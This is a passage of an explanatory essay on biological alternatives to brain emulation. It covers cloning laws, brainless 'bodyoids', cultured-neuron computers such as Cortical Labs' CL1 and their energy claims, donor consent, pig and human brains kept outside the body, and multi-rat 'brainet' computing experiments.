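People already exaggerate this kind of cloning. In July 2026 the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said he had "cloned" himself as a newborn. But Landymore (2026) explains in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* that Johnson actually had a supply of reprogrammed stem cells.

A body grown without a working brain is almost the reverse of an emulation, since it reproduces the body and leaves out the mind. Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025), in *Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, call such bodies "bodyoids" and suggest using them for research and as a source of organs. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Propose 'Bodyoids' To Address Medical Research and Organ Shortage Challenges*, the method would combine stem cells, an artificial womb and genetic changes that stop the brain developing. No artificial womb can yet grow such a body,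 and Charlesworth and his colleagues themselves call the ethical concerns substantial.

In March 2026 R3 Bio, a Californian startup, said it had raised money to develop monkey "organ sacks" as an alternative to animal testing. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* relays an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which reported that the founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" of humans that might one day receive the brains of ageing people. The company denies that it intends to create human clones. Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones* mentions a 2023 letter, signed by Schloendorn, that discussed "body replacement cloning". MIT Technology Review found no evidence that R3 had cloned a person or any animal larger than a rodent, according to Інше ТВ's *Біснуваті старці хочуть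 жити вічно* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the investigation.

"Brainless" is misleading here, because the same account describes a body with enough brain to stay alive and says that Schloendorn was inspired by children born without most of their cortex. Whether such a body could feel anything would depend on what the remaining brain tissue does. The transplant plan would move the original brain into a younger body rather than copy anyone's mind, so the brain would keep its memories but be no younger.

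A chemically preserved brain awaiting scanning contains the person's wiring but computes nothing. Like an emulation's saved file, it can be stored for decades, but there is only one copy, and current scanning methods would destroy it. An emulation exists only once someone builds a working model from the scan, which will never be possible if the preservation missed something important. Cloning the person from a leftover skin cell would not recover the lost information.

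An emulation could run beside its living original only if someone invented a scan that left the brain intact. At first both would remember the same life and might expect to go home to the same flat. They would then diverge because they would receive different signals and the biological brain has noise of its own. Two emulations started from one file could in principle stay identical, but only while their inputs were identical. The original would not feel the emulation's pain and would still face death. This case bears on whether a person could survive a scan that destroys the brain, because the emulation would be the same whether or not the original lived.

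### What cloning laws cover

In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34 for a declaration on human cloning, with 37 countries abstaining and 36 absent (UN News, *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning*, 2005). The *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) asks states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity or with protecting human life. This could mean that all human cloning conflicts with them, or that states need to ban only the kinds that do. The declaration doesn't define cloning, so a government could argue that it covers emulation. But the whole text is about the life sciences, and because it isn't binding, nobody could enforce it against someone who built an emulation.

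The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) does bind the states that ratify it, and is much more precise. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being "genetically identical" to another, living or dead, and defines this as having the same nuclear gene set. An emulation has no cell nucleus or genes. A very detailed one might include a description of the genes in each neuron, but the protocol would apply only if a court treated that description as a gene set and the software as a human being. The protocol would not stop anyone growing an organoid either, since the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) says the protocol doesn't prohibit cloning techniques in cell biology.

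National laws mostly regulate embryos:

- Canada defines a human clone as an embryo with chromosomes from a single person, and bans making one for any purpose. Health Canada's *Prohibitions related to scientific research and clinical applications* gives the maximum penalty as ten years in prison and a fine of $500,000.
- In Britain, the notes to the UK government's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) explain that nobody may place a cloned embryo in a woman.
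- New South Wales' *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* (2003) has a wider definition of an embryo, which includes the product of any process that starts the organised development of a "biological entity with a human nuclear genome".
- The United States has no federal ban, only limits on federal funding. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* lists seven states that ban all human cloning and ten that ban only cloning to produce children.

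*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed 30 countries and found none with laws or guidelines that permitted cloning to produce a child, though some had no law on it. It also describes a British case in which a court interpreted such a law broadly. A 1990 act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which the method used to clone Dolly the sheep does not involve, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the act covered embryos made by that method. Applying the act to software, which never develops into an organism, would be a much bigger step than applying it to a new way of making a human embryo.

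The law is less clear on bodies without brains. If one began as a cloned embryo, Canadian law would forbid creating the embryo. It would also forbid keeping the embryo outside a woman's body for more than 14 days, which rules out an artificial womb. If the body grew directly from stem cells, its legality would depend on whether its early stages counted as an embryo. The European protocol lets each country define "human being", and the Dutch government has said it takes the term to mean someone who has been born.

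None of these laws would apply to an emulation. Under the Canadian ban, a scientist could go to prison for making a cloned embryo of a few cells, but running a thousand copies of an adult's mind would not count as cloning. Yet some of the reasons behind the laws apply even more strongly to emulation. The *Explanatory Report* objects that cloning lets a third party determine someone's genes in advance and makes people into instruments. Whoever builds an emulation also determines its memories and character, and may be building it specifically to work. Under other laws, destroying a living person's brain to copy it would still ordinarily be homicide.

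## Computers that use living human neurons

Companies now sell and rent out cultured human neurons as computing hardware. The best-known product is the CL1, which the Melbourne company Cortical Labs has sold since 2025. Punto Informatico's *Data center usa neuroni umani per l'AI* gives the price as $35,000, or $300 a week to rent. The rent comes to about $1.79 an hour, slightly less than for one H100. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit reports that about 40 customers own a CL1 or pay for remote access, and that 4,000 people are on the waiting list.

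### From a blood sample to a working device

Technicians isolate certain cells from a small sample of blood or skin, turn them into stem cells and grow neurons from those. Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, says in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that this gives an "indefinite supply", so one donation could provide neurons for many devices for years.

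In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) made the neurons in two ways. In the first, they used chemicals for about a month to steer stem cells towards becoming cortex. They then put roughly a million cells on each chip, and widespread activity began around day 80. In the second, they used a virus to insert a gene that turns stem cells directly into neurons, which became active within 14 to 24 days.

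The neurons grow over a grid of electrodes and form connections that nobody designed. The CL1's grid has 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable. If the culture has 800,000 cells, there is one usable electrode for about every 13,000 cells.

Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, used a CL1 to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each picture to 16 squares and assigned each square to an electrode. The square's brightness set the spacing of a short burst of pulses. Software then classified the digit based on which electrodes picked up the earliest spikes. The team had fitted this software to the culture's responses beforehand and did not change it during the test. The culture received 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second after a correct answer, and 5 per second for four seconds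 after a wrong one.

This feedback is based on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems adjust their activity to make their inputs more predictable. The short burst is meant to be predictable and the long one unpredictable, so the culture should drift towards activity that triggers the short one.

In the best session, accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 91.9% without feedback. The software did not change, so any real improvement must have come from the cells. But the improvement is small, and this was the best of 55 sessions with this type of coding, all on a single culture. With the other types of coding, the best accuracy fell once feedback began, in one case from 86% to 62%. With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 51%, compared with 25% for guessing.

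### Pong, and whether the cells learned

The best-known evidence that a culture can improve with feedback comes from a 2022 experiment by Kagan and colleagues with the arcade game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where and how often they stimulated the culture. Activity in some areas of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, the culture received a tenth of a second of regular stimulation. After a miss, it received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

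The team ran 138 sessions with 11 human cultures and 101 with nine mouse cultures. They compared these with chips that held only nutrient fluid, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball, and a paddle moved by computer-generated noise. Only the cultures that received signals about the ball had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five, and by then they outperformed every control group. The human cultures started out worse than the fluid-only chips and the noise-driven paddle, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the level of those controls.

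In another 486 sessions, the team varied the feedback. Rallies grew significantly longer only when hits and misses were followed by the usual stimulation. When a miss was followed by a period without stimulation instead, cultures did not improve significantly over the session, though they still outperformed cultures whose ball kept bouncing after a miss.

This is good evidence that feedback changed the cells' activity in a useful direction, but weaker evidence that the cells were pursuing a goal. Stimulation can alter how neurons fire regardless of what they did beforehand, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern of stimulation differed between the conditions. A stronger test would replay the feedback from one culture's game to another culture, so that both received the same stimulation but only the first could influence it. The improvement also didn't reliably last, and cultures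 seemed to start afresh at each session.

Researchers in California found a similar pattern in mouse organoids trained to balance a pole on a simulated cart. According to UC Santa Cruz, the organoids succeeded 46% of the time when an algorithm chose the training signals based on their results, and 4.5% of the time when the signals were random. Both groups received stimulation, so stimulation alone doesn't explain the difference. But Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* that the improvement vanished after about 45 minutes of inactivity.

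The title of the Pong paper includes the claim that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Thirty scientists, including Balci and Ben Hamed, responded with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), a letter to the journal. They disputed that a single layer of neurons could show intelligent and sentient behaviour, and called the hostile reaction from other scientists legitimate. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, and that intelligence has at least 71 published definitions.

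Their paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that learned its owner's habits might meet this definition, so the result has no bearing on whether the cells feel anything, which is what most people would mean by sentience. The claim about learning is less disputed. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), called the work robust but unsurprising, since neurons in a brain also change their firing in response to input and feedback. She described the results as simple circuit responses, not intelligence in a dish, which seems the fairest reading of the data.

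### Using tissue that does not have to learn

In reservoir computing, the tissue doesn't need to learn anything. It only has to respond to signals in a complicated but repeatable way and keep a brief trace of earlier ones. Its state x depends on its previous state and the new input u, and software turns that state into an answer y:

x(t) = F(x(t−1), u(t)),  y(t) = W·x(t).

F stands for whatever the tissue does, and nobody has to understand or control it. Training changes only W, the weights the software gives to each recorded signal, which ordinary regression can find quickly.

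Cai, Guo and colleagues built one such system, Brainoware, in 2023. They placed a human brain organoid on a dense grid of electrodes and trained the system to recognise which of eight Japanese men was pronouncing a vowel. Sibnet's *Искусственный мозг подключили к компьютеру*, a Russian news report, says they used 240 recordings and two days of training. The review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy rose from about 51% to 78%. Guessing would give 12.5%. The system also predicted the values of a chaotic equation, with a score of 0.82 according to another review, *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*.

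The organoid's connections also changed during the experiment, so both the tissue and the readout may have contributed to the improvement. But flat electrodes reach only the neurons at an organoid's surface, so most of the tissue has no direct contact with the computer.

A high score doesn't show that the tissue was useful, because the classifier might have done as well without it. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier at the University of Bristol tested this in an October 2026 study, described in IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy*. They turned Braille letters into patterns of stimulation and trained a classifier on the organoids' responses. It identified 61% of letters using one organoid and 83% using three. A classifier that worked directly on the stimulation patterns, with no organoid, scored 82%. Using one organoid therefore made the letters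 harder to recognise, and using three gave about the same score as using none.

Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln tested the CL1 as a reservoir and released a preprint in September 2026. According to Yeni Akit, the team found that the neurons have short-term memory and process information non-linearly, which means that their response to two signals together is not the sum of their responses to each. A reservoir needs both properties.

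The team then trained the system to play the racing game Mario Kart. Samitha Somathilaka, a researcher in the laboratory, says that training the neurons themselves could take days, while the reservoir method takes minutes. In unpublished follow-up work, the system could still play Mario Kart after training on other tasks. The cells may have retained something about the game, or, if the team had saved the Mario Kart readout, the cells' responses may only have stayed stable enough for it to keep working. As with Braille, the most informative comparison would be the same readout with no neurons.

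### Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. They played clumsily, and the character they controlled died often. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'* reports that Sean Cole, an independent developer with little experience of biological computing, built the system in about a week.

In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) examined Cole's published code. One program turns the game's picture into electrical stimulation, and another, the decoder, turns the resulting spike counts into moves. Both run on ordinary chips, as do the learning algorithm and the reward calculation. In the notes, Cole warns that the decoder tends to become a "policy head", meaning it may itself learn to play the game rather than rely on the neurons.

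Scientific American reports that the combined system outperformed the algorithm alone and takes this as a sign that the cells contributed. They may have, but an irregular signal can also help a learning algorithm by making it try more moves. A better test would replace the live spikes with random ones of the same frequency. Cole included settings that let others test whether the cells matter. Until someone publishes such a test, the Doom video mainly shows that the CL1 is easy to program.

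### The rack in Singapore

On 6 August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs showed guests a rack of 20 CL1s. NUS Medicine (2026) describes the rack as a prototype for a "Biological Data Centre" and says it offers a way to expand AI capacity with less power. The announcement contains no energy figures or neuron count.

Reports of the neuron count differ. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 800,000 per unit, or 16 million in the rack, about as many as in a frog's brain. The Russian broadcaster RTVI, citing The Straits Times, gives at least 200,000 per unit. Both may be right, since Kagan says a unit can house about 800,000 neurons, while the Doom demonstration used 200,000. The rack would then have between 4 million and 16 million neurons, at most about a five-thousandth of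 the number in a human brain.

Cortical Labs says each unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026). Twenty units would use only 500 watts, so shared equipment may use the rest, or a full rack may hold more than 20 units. The Romanian site ITMania reports that Cortical Labs sells CL1s in packs of 30, which would use 750 watts. Some reports mistakenly gave 850 to 1,000 watts for each unit, as did The Next Web before it corrected the figure.

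Each unit has pumps, a gas mixer, filters and temperature control, and technicians feed the cells every three days. The cells last up to six months. Replacement cells will have formed different connections, so an owner would probably have to recalibrate the software and repeat any training, whereas a trained network on a chip can be copied.

The partners plan to expand to up to 1,000 units in Singapore, alongside 120 in Melbourne, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*. A thousand full units would have 800 million neurons in total, less than 1% of the number in a human brain.

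### Power per neuron

Claims about the efficiency of living-neuron computers are often based on the efficiency of the whole brain. Feng Guo, one of Brainoware's creators, told Scientific American that silicon hardware would need at least a million times as much energy to match the computing power of a brain, which runs on 20 watts. Neuroscience News' *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing* makes a similar comparison when describing a device from Princeton. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out remote access to 16 organoids, claims a millionfold energy saving for its own processors.

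A brain's efficiency does not carry over to a dish, because a machine has to do the work of the body.

| System | Power | Neurons | Power per neuron, nanowatts | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 W | 86 billion | 0.23 | 1× |
| Whole human body at rest | 100 W | 86 billion | 1.2 | 5× |
| One CL1, full | 25 W | 800,000 | 31,000 | 130,000× |
| One CL1, as in the Doom video | 25 W | 200,000 | 125,000 | 540,000× |
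| Singapore rack, high neuron count | 800–1,000 W | 16 million | 50,000–63,000 | 210,000–270,000× |
| Singapore rack, low neuron count | 800–1,000 W | 4 million | 200,000–250,000 | 860,000–1,100,000× |

A full CL1 uses about 27,000 times as much power per neuron as a human does, even counting the power used by the whole body and not just the brain. Intel's Hala Point uses about 2,300 nanowatts per artificial neuron, a fourteenth of what the CL1 uses per neuron, though its neurons are far simpler than living ones.

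Almost none of the CL1's 25 watts goes to the cells. If cultured neurons use as much power as neurons in a brain, its 800,000 need about 0.2 milliwatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. The cells may use less energy than a handheld calculator, but the whole system can't, although Hon Weng Chong, Cortical Labs' chief executive, has said that it does.

Even if Guo's millionfold figure is right for the brain, this overhead would leave the CL1 only two to seven times as efficient as silicon, assuming that a neuron in a dish does as much useful work as one in a brain. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right instead, the brain is only 23 times as efficient as the Rubin chip, and the chip would be at least 6,000 times as efficient as the CL1.

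More neurons per unit would help, because the pumps and heaters would not have to grow in proportion. But a unit would need nearly 5 billion neurons to close a 6,000-fold gap. Tissue that thick would need something like blood vessels, and electrodes that reach inside it. The Princeton device, which combines neurons and electronics in three dimensions, is an early attempt at such electrodes. Its makers recorded from and stimulated the network for more than six months.

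### A benchmark for the energy claim

To settle the energy claim, someone would have to measure the energy per completed task, e:

e = (P·t + G) / n.

Here P is the total power used, including by life support and the computers that encode and decode the signals, and t is the running time. G is a share of the energy needed to grow the cells and replace them every six months, and n is the number of tasks completed to an agreed standard. The tester would compare e for the living device with e for the best low-power chip on the same task, and repeat the test with artificial spikes in place of the neurons.

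No such benchmark exists for the Singapore rack. The Next Web and IO+ both note that no performance figures have been published, and Punto Informatico reports that Cortical Labs has not disclosed how much energy an operation takes.

In the Dresden experiment by Schottlender and colleagues, a session of 1,000 digits took about three hours. At 25 watts, that is roughly 270 joules per digit, not counting the outside software or the three-hour rest that followed. Each picture had only 16 squares, and a program that checked whether the middle was empty would probably separate most zeros from ones. That takes a few dozen operations at most, and the arithmetic would use far less than a millionth of a joule on a modern chip. The experiment was not designed to save energy, and a better design could use much less, but energy use would have to fall by a factor of hundreds of millions to compete on this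 task.

### Whether denser chips weaken the case

Denser and more efficient chips make living neurons less attractive as general-purpose hardware. Each improvement in chips' operations per watt raises the number of neurons a culture would need to compete, and the pumps and heaters that keep the culture alive are mature technology, unlikely to improve as fast.

Cortical Labs also argues that neurons learn from less data. The best evidence is its work with Honda Research Institute Europe, *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), in which cultures steered through a simulated space and guided a robot dog. The team tried about 1,300 configurations on 26 cultures, over more than 4,000 hours. IBTimes UK reports that the cultures in the selected configurations outperformed an optimised Deep Q-Network, a standard learning program, with the same amount of practice.

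This advantage is real but narrow. Deep Q-Networks are known for needing a lot of practice, so they are easy to beat on this measure. Learning from little practice is also less valuable when chips are cheap, because a program can play millions of simulated rounds overnight, while neurons can only work in real time. The advantage would matter most where more examples can't be obtained, for instance with a new kind of fraud. Chong presents biological computing as a supplement to AI "in areas where data is sparse", but nobody has yet shown a culture doing such a job better than current AI.

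Denser chips hardly affect the case for using these devices in medicine. Drugs for brain disorders act on neurons, so a company testing one has good reason to use human neurons. Kagan says that cells in a simulated game respond to drugs differently from cells that receive no input, which would make a device like the CL1 useful even if it had no commercial value as a computer. David Haussler, who worked on the pole-balancing experiment, says that the team aims to advance brain research and treat disease, not to replace computers. On present evidence, medical research is a more promising use of these devices than computing.

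### The people whose cells they are

Both human cell lines in the Pong experiment came from the foreskins of newborn boys, so any consent must have come from someone else, presumably the parents, and probably years before anyone proposed connecting the cells to a video game. Kagan and colleagues state that they followed Australia's national rules on human research and their agreement with the cell supplier. Neither their ethics statement nor their description of the cell lines mentions what the parents were told. According to *Australian Researchers Teach Disembodied Human Brain Cells to Play Doom* (Miller, 2026), the neurons in the Doom video came from donated blood. The NUS Medicine announcement says that the Singapore neurons come from stem cells but doesn't mention donors.

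Whether a donor's consent covers commercial computing depends on the form the donor signed. The Australian rules let people agree to one project, to related projects or to any future research. Even the broadest option covers only research, and selling computing time from a data centre is not obviously research. The uses Chong lists include humanoid robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection. In-Q-Tel, a venture fund set up by the CIA, has invested in the company. Someone who gave blood to help cure dementia might reasonably object to some of these uses or to this investor.

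The 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which many laboratories follow, call for informed consent from donors and advise telling them that the research may have commercial value. They don't require specialised review for brain organoids, because the society saw no evidence that organoids could be conscious or feel pain, but they do ask researchers to watch for new concerns as organoids become more complex. The society wrote the guidelines with medicine and basic science in mind, and a donor told only that the research may have commercial value would not learn from this that the cells might become part of a computer.

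Ethical review of later uses is uneven. Cortical Labs requires customers to get ethics approval before using a CL1, according to Punto Informatico. The Bristol team bought its organoids from FinalSpark and needed no new approval, because the material already existed.

The usual defence of broad consent is that nobody could do much research if they had to contact every donor about every new experiment. The donor also loses nothing physically when a laboratory finds another use for the cells. This defence is much weaker for a computing company. One donation can supply neurons indefinitely, so the company needs only a few donors and could easily recruit new ones, tell them exactly what it plans to sell, and let them refuse.

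## Brains kept outside the body and brains given new inputs

A whole human brain has been wired by a lifetime of learning, unlike the neurons in a CL1, which start untrained. Using such a brain as a processor would require keeping it working without its body, then giving it tasks through inputs and outputs it did not develop with. Researchers have made progress on both problems, but in separate experiments.

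### Pig brains on a machine

A mammal loses consciousness within seconds when blood stops reaching its brain, and the brain's energy stores run out within minutes. Many scientists assumed that brain cells died soon afterwards. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, tested this on the brains of pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected each brain's arteries to a machine called BrainEx and ran the machine for six hours at body temperature. BrainEx pumps an artificial fluid in pulses, as a heart would, adds oxygen to it and filters out waste. The fluid carries oxygen on haemoglobin but contains no blood cells.

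The team used about 300 brains, mostly to develop the method, and reported results from 32 that received the full treatment. Their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to a substance from bacteria. The tissue used oxygen at about the rate of a living brain, though it used more glucose than normal. Brains that received a simpler fluid swelled, and flow through them had stopped by the end of the six hours.

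After the six hours, the team cut slices from the hippocampus, a region needed to form memories. Neurons in the slices fired when stimulated and received spontaneous signals from their neighbours. But electrodes on the surface of the whole brain had recorded no organised activity at any point.

The whole brain may have been silent because the damage was too great for its neurons to work together, or because some of the drugs in the fluid block neural activity. Preparing the slices washed the drugs out, which might be why neurons fired in the slices and not in the whole brain. Vrselja and colleagues did not want to restore awareness, and kept anaesthetics ready in case activity returned.

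A later experiment suggests that the delay after death matters a great deal. In *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024), Guo, Yin and colleagues pumped a blood-based fluid through isolated pig brains, starting about ten minutes after circulation stopped. Within half an hour they recorded alpha and beta waves, rhythms of roughly 8 to 30 cycles per second that are common in waking brains. The waves disappeared after three to five hours in four of the five brains. When the team added a working pig liver to the circuit, the waves lasted the full six hours in all five. The liver may have helped by making ketones, which the brain can use as fuel.

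The team then left other brains without blood flow for longer before connecting them to the machine and a liver:

| Time without blood flow | Alpha or beta waves |
|---|---|
| About 14 minutes | Until the end, in all five brains |
| 30 minutes | Until the end, in four of five |
| 50 minutes | Until the end, in all five |
| 60 minutes | Appeared in every brain, but faded after three to four hours |
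| 4 hours | None |

So a large brain can produce organised electrical activity outside the body for at least six hours, if the machine takes over soon enough. The last row also suggests that drugs were not the only reason for the lack of such activity in 2019, although the two teams used different fluids. The waves don't show that the pigs' brains were conscious, because some patients in deep comas also have alpha waves. Nobody gave the brains a task, so it is also unknown whether they could have done anything useful.

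The experiment that kept brain activity closest to normal left the brain in the head. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, separated the blood supply of the head from that of the body in two anaesthetised pigs. A computer-controlled pump copied each pig's own pulse and blood pressure for five hours, and the brain's electrical activity barely changed. This is good evidence that a machine can replace the heart in supplying the brain with blood, but not that it can replace the rest of the body, because the pigs' nerves were still connected.

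### Bexorg's human brains

Bexorg, a company in Connecticut, now uses BrainEx on donated human brains to test drugs. OKDIARIO's *In the U.S., scientists are keeping human brains "alive" outside the body* puts the total at more than 700 brains, citing reports based on an article in the journal Science. According to Lledo's *Neither alive nor dead*, the company gets the brains through organisations that collect organs for transplant, and connects them to BrainEx within hours of death.

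Technicians stitch four ports into each brain's blood vessels, then circulate the artificial fluid and a drug under test. They add propofol, a common anaesthetic, to suppress electrical activity. After about 24 hours they cut the brain into hundreds of pieces to see where the drug went and what it did. Futurism's *Dead or Alive?* reports that the company plans to process up to 1,600 brains a year with a robotic arm.

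These brains have an advantage over mice or cultured cells for drug testing because they carry the effects of decades of ageing, illness and medication. The pharmaceutical company Biohaven has tested drugs on 130 of them. According to The Debrief's *This Startup is Reviving Human Brains to Explore New Treatments*, Biohaven found that the best dose of its drug was a twentieth of what it had expected. A lower dose could spare patients side effects, but outsiders can't yet check how well the brains predict what happens in living people, because Bexorg has published only its work on pigs. The tests would also miss a drug's risk of causing seizures, because the brains' electrical activity is suppressed.

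Bexorg gave these brains drugs and collected chemical measurements and tissue from them. It did not use them for computing. It sent the neurons no signals to process, and used propofol to stop them from processing any of their own. A brain that lasts 24 hours would be usable for computing for far less time than the cells in a CL1, which last up to six months. Bexorg hopes to extend the 24 hours to two weeks.

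Bexorg says that its method "can never bring the research brain back to consciousness", which is probably right given the present delays and drugs. But "never" is too strong for the technology in general, because Guo and colleagues restored alpha and beta waves in isolated pig brains and made the waves last longer by adding a liver. A team that received a brain within minutes of death and left out the anaesthetic could not rely on Bexorg's experience to rule out awareness.

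### Sending signals to a different part of the brain

To serve as a general processor, a brain must stay active and also process signals that evolution and experience did not prepare it for. The best-known evidence that brains can handle such signals comes from ferrets.

In a newborn ferret, surgeons can remove the normal input to the part of the brain that relays sound, so that nerve fibres from the eye grow into it instead. The auditory cortex then receives signals from the eye for the rest of the animal's life. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the rewired auditory cortex develops clusters of neurons that respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, which are typical of the visual cortex.

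Researchers in the same laboratory also tested what rewired ferrets perceived. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the animals to go to one place for a sound and another for a light, using lights that were processed by the normal side. When they later showed lights that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets went to the place for lights, not the place for sounds. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through this pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

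The result shows that the function of a region of cortex depends heavily on the signals it receives while it develops. It is weaker evidence that an adult brain could take on any task, because the surgeons operated on newborns and the new input was still ordinary vision from a normal eye in a moving animal.

Adults can adapt too, but more slowly and less completely. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 vibrating points that pressed a television camera's picture onto a blind person's back. Users learned to recognise faces and common objects. They did much better when they could move the camera themselves, because they could then learn how each movement changed the pattern on their skin. In this technique, called sensory substitution, people learn a new code through an existing sense. It requires no brain surgery, but the brain still needs a body to receive the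 vibrations and explore.

### Four rats as a computer

Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University has tried to use several brains together as what it calls an organic computer. In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (2015), Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues implanted electrodes in the region that handles touch on both sides of rats' brains. They delivered pulses of current to one side and recorded the response on the other. In most tests they combined recordings from four rats, covering 15 to 66 neurons in total.

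In the first classification test, the rats received either a train of 20 pulses or two short bursts of four pulses each. They were supposed to synchronize their brain activity in response to the long train but not the bursts. Software calculated how closely each rat's activity matched the average of the others. If at least three rats passed a threshold, the software counted the answer as "long train". The rats were thirsty and got water for a correct answer.

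They scored 61%, compared with 53% in sessions without any stimulation. The team then replaced the fixed threshold with a program that learned which neurons were most informative and gave them more weight, which raised the score to 74%. The later tests built on this classification, with software doing more of the work:

| Task | Score | Without stimulation | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
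| Tell two signals apart, fixed rule | 61% | 53% | Compared the rats' activity with a threshold |
| Tell two signals apart, adaptive program | 74% | 54% | Learned how much weight to give each neuron |
| Copy a two-colour picture | 87% of pixels | Not reported | Turned each pixel into a signal and rebuilt the picture |
| Pass a signal through three rats and back to the first | 35% | 8% | Read each rat's answer and chose the signal for the next |
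| Compare two signals and report the result | 45% | 23% | Made the comparison |
| Forecast changes in the chance of rain | 41% | 17% | Applied the weather rule |

The scores below 50% are better than they look, because each required several correct answers in a row. In the third-last row, for example, all four steps had to succeed, so guessing would give about 6%. However, software did the impressive part of each task. In the weather test, a rise in temperature and a fall in air pressure meant that rain was becoming more likely. The rats identified which signal they had received for each measurement. A program then looked up the forecast for that combination and sent it to the rats as another signal to identify. The rats never combined temperature with pressure, and a program that applied the rule directly would have made the same forecast without their errors.

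The memory test has the same weakness. It measured how well a message was preserved through four noisy readings. No rat had to remember a signal from one trial to the next, because the computer stored each answer and passed it on.

Pais-Vieira and colleagues have good evidence that the rats were more than passive conductors. Scores in the classification test fell from 74% to 61% under anaesthesia. In an earlier test, where the rats only had to synchronise their activity, performance fell below chance when the team stopped giving them water. Groups of rats also outperformed single rats, though one would expect this from averaging several unreliable readings. Recording from more neurons improved the results, and the improvement had not levelled off, so better electrodes would probably help.

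Speed was a much bigger problem. A trial took about 25 seconds, and when the team cut it to 10, accuracy fell to 63%. If the two signals are equally likely and the errors are symmetrical, the information gained from one trial is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the fraction of correct answers. At 74% this comes to 0.17 bits, so the four rats delivered one bit of information about every two and a half minutes. Copying a picture of 10 by 10 pixels would take more than 40 minutes.

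Brain regions may be better suited to tasks close to their normal function. In a companion experiment, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, had two or three monkeys control a virtual arm together through their brain activity. In one version, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal movement and the other its vertical movement. With long training, the animals' behaviour and neural activity became more coordinated. Software still translated the activity into movement, but the monkeys were planning where an arm should go, which their brains already do.

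### Searching images with a volunteer's brain

The most practical way to use a brain's processing is to leave the brain in the body and supply information through the normal senses. Engineers at Columbia University did this in 2006 by asking volunteers to look for a certain kind of picture, then showing them about ten pictures a second while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. When a volunteer noticed a target picture, a characteristic response appeared in the recording within about half a second. A classifier trained on that person's responses detected it, and software moved the picture towards the front of the sequence. In sequences of 2,500 pictures, this put 92% of the targets among the first 250, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

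The volunteer's brain recognised the objects, which software did poorly in 2006, and the classifier only had to detect that recognition had happened. But the volunteer used an ability they already had, and the machine received at most ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits, a second. Image-recognition software can now do most such searches without a volunteer.

### Fly wiring and video games

An emulation would remove some of these obstacles, since a program can stimulate or read any simulated neuron without surgery. Several developers tried this with the fruit fly in September 2026, just after *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the completed map of the male fly's central nervous system. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that within days they were using the map to play Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

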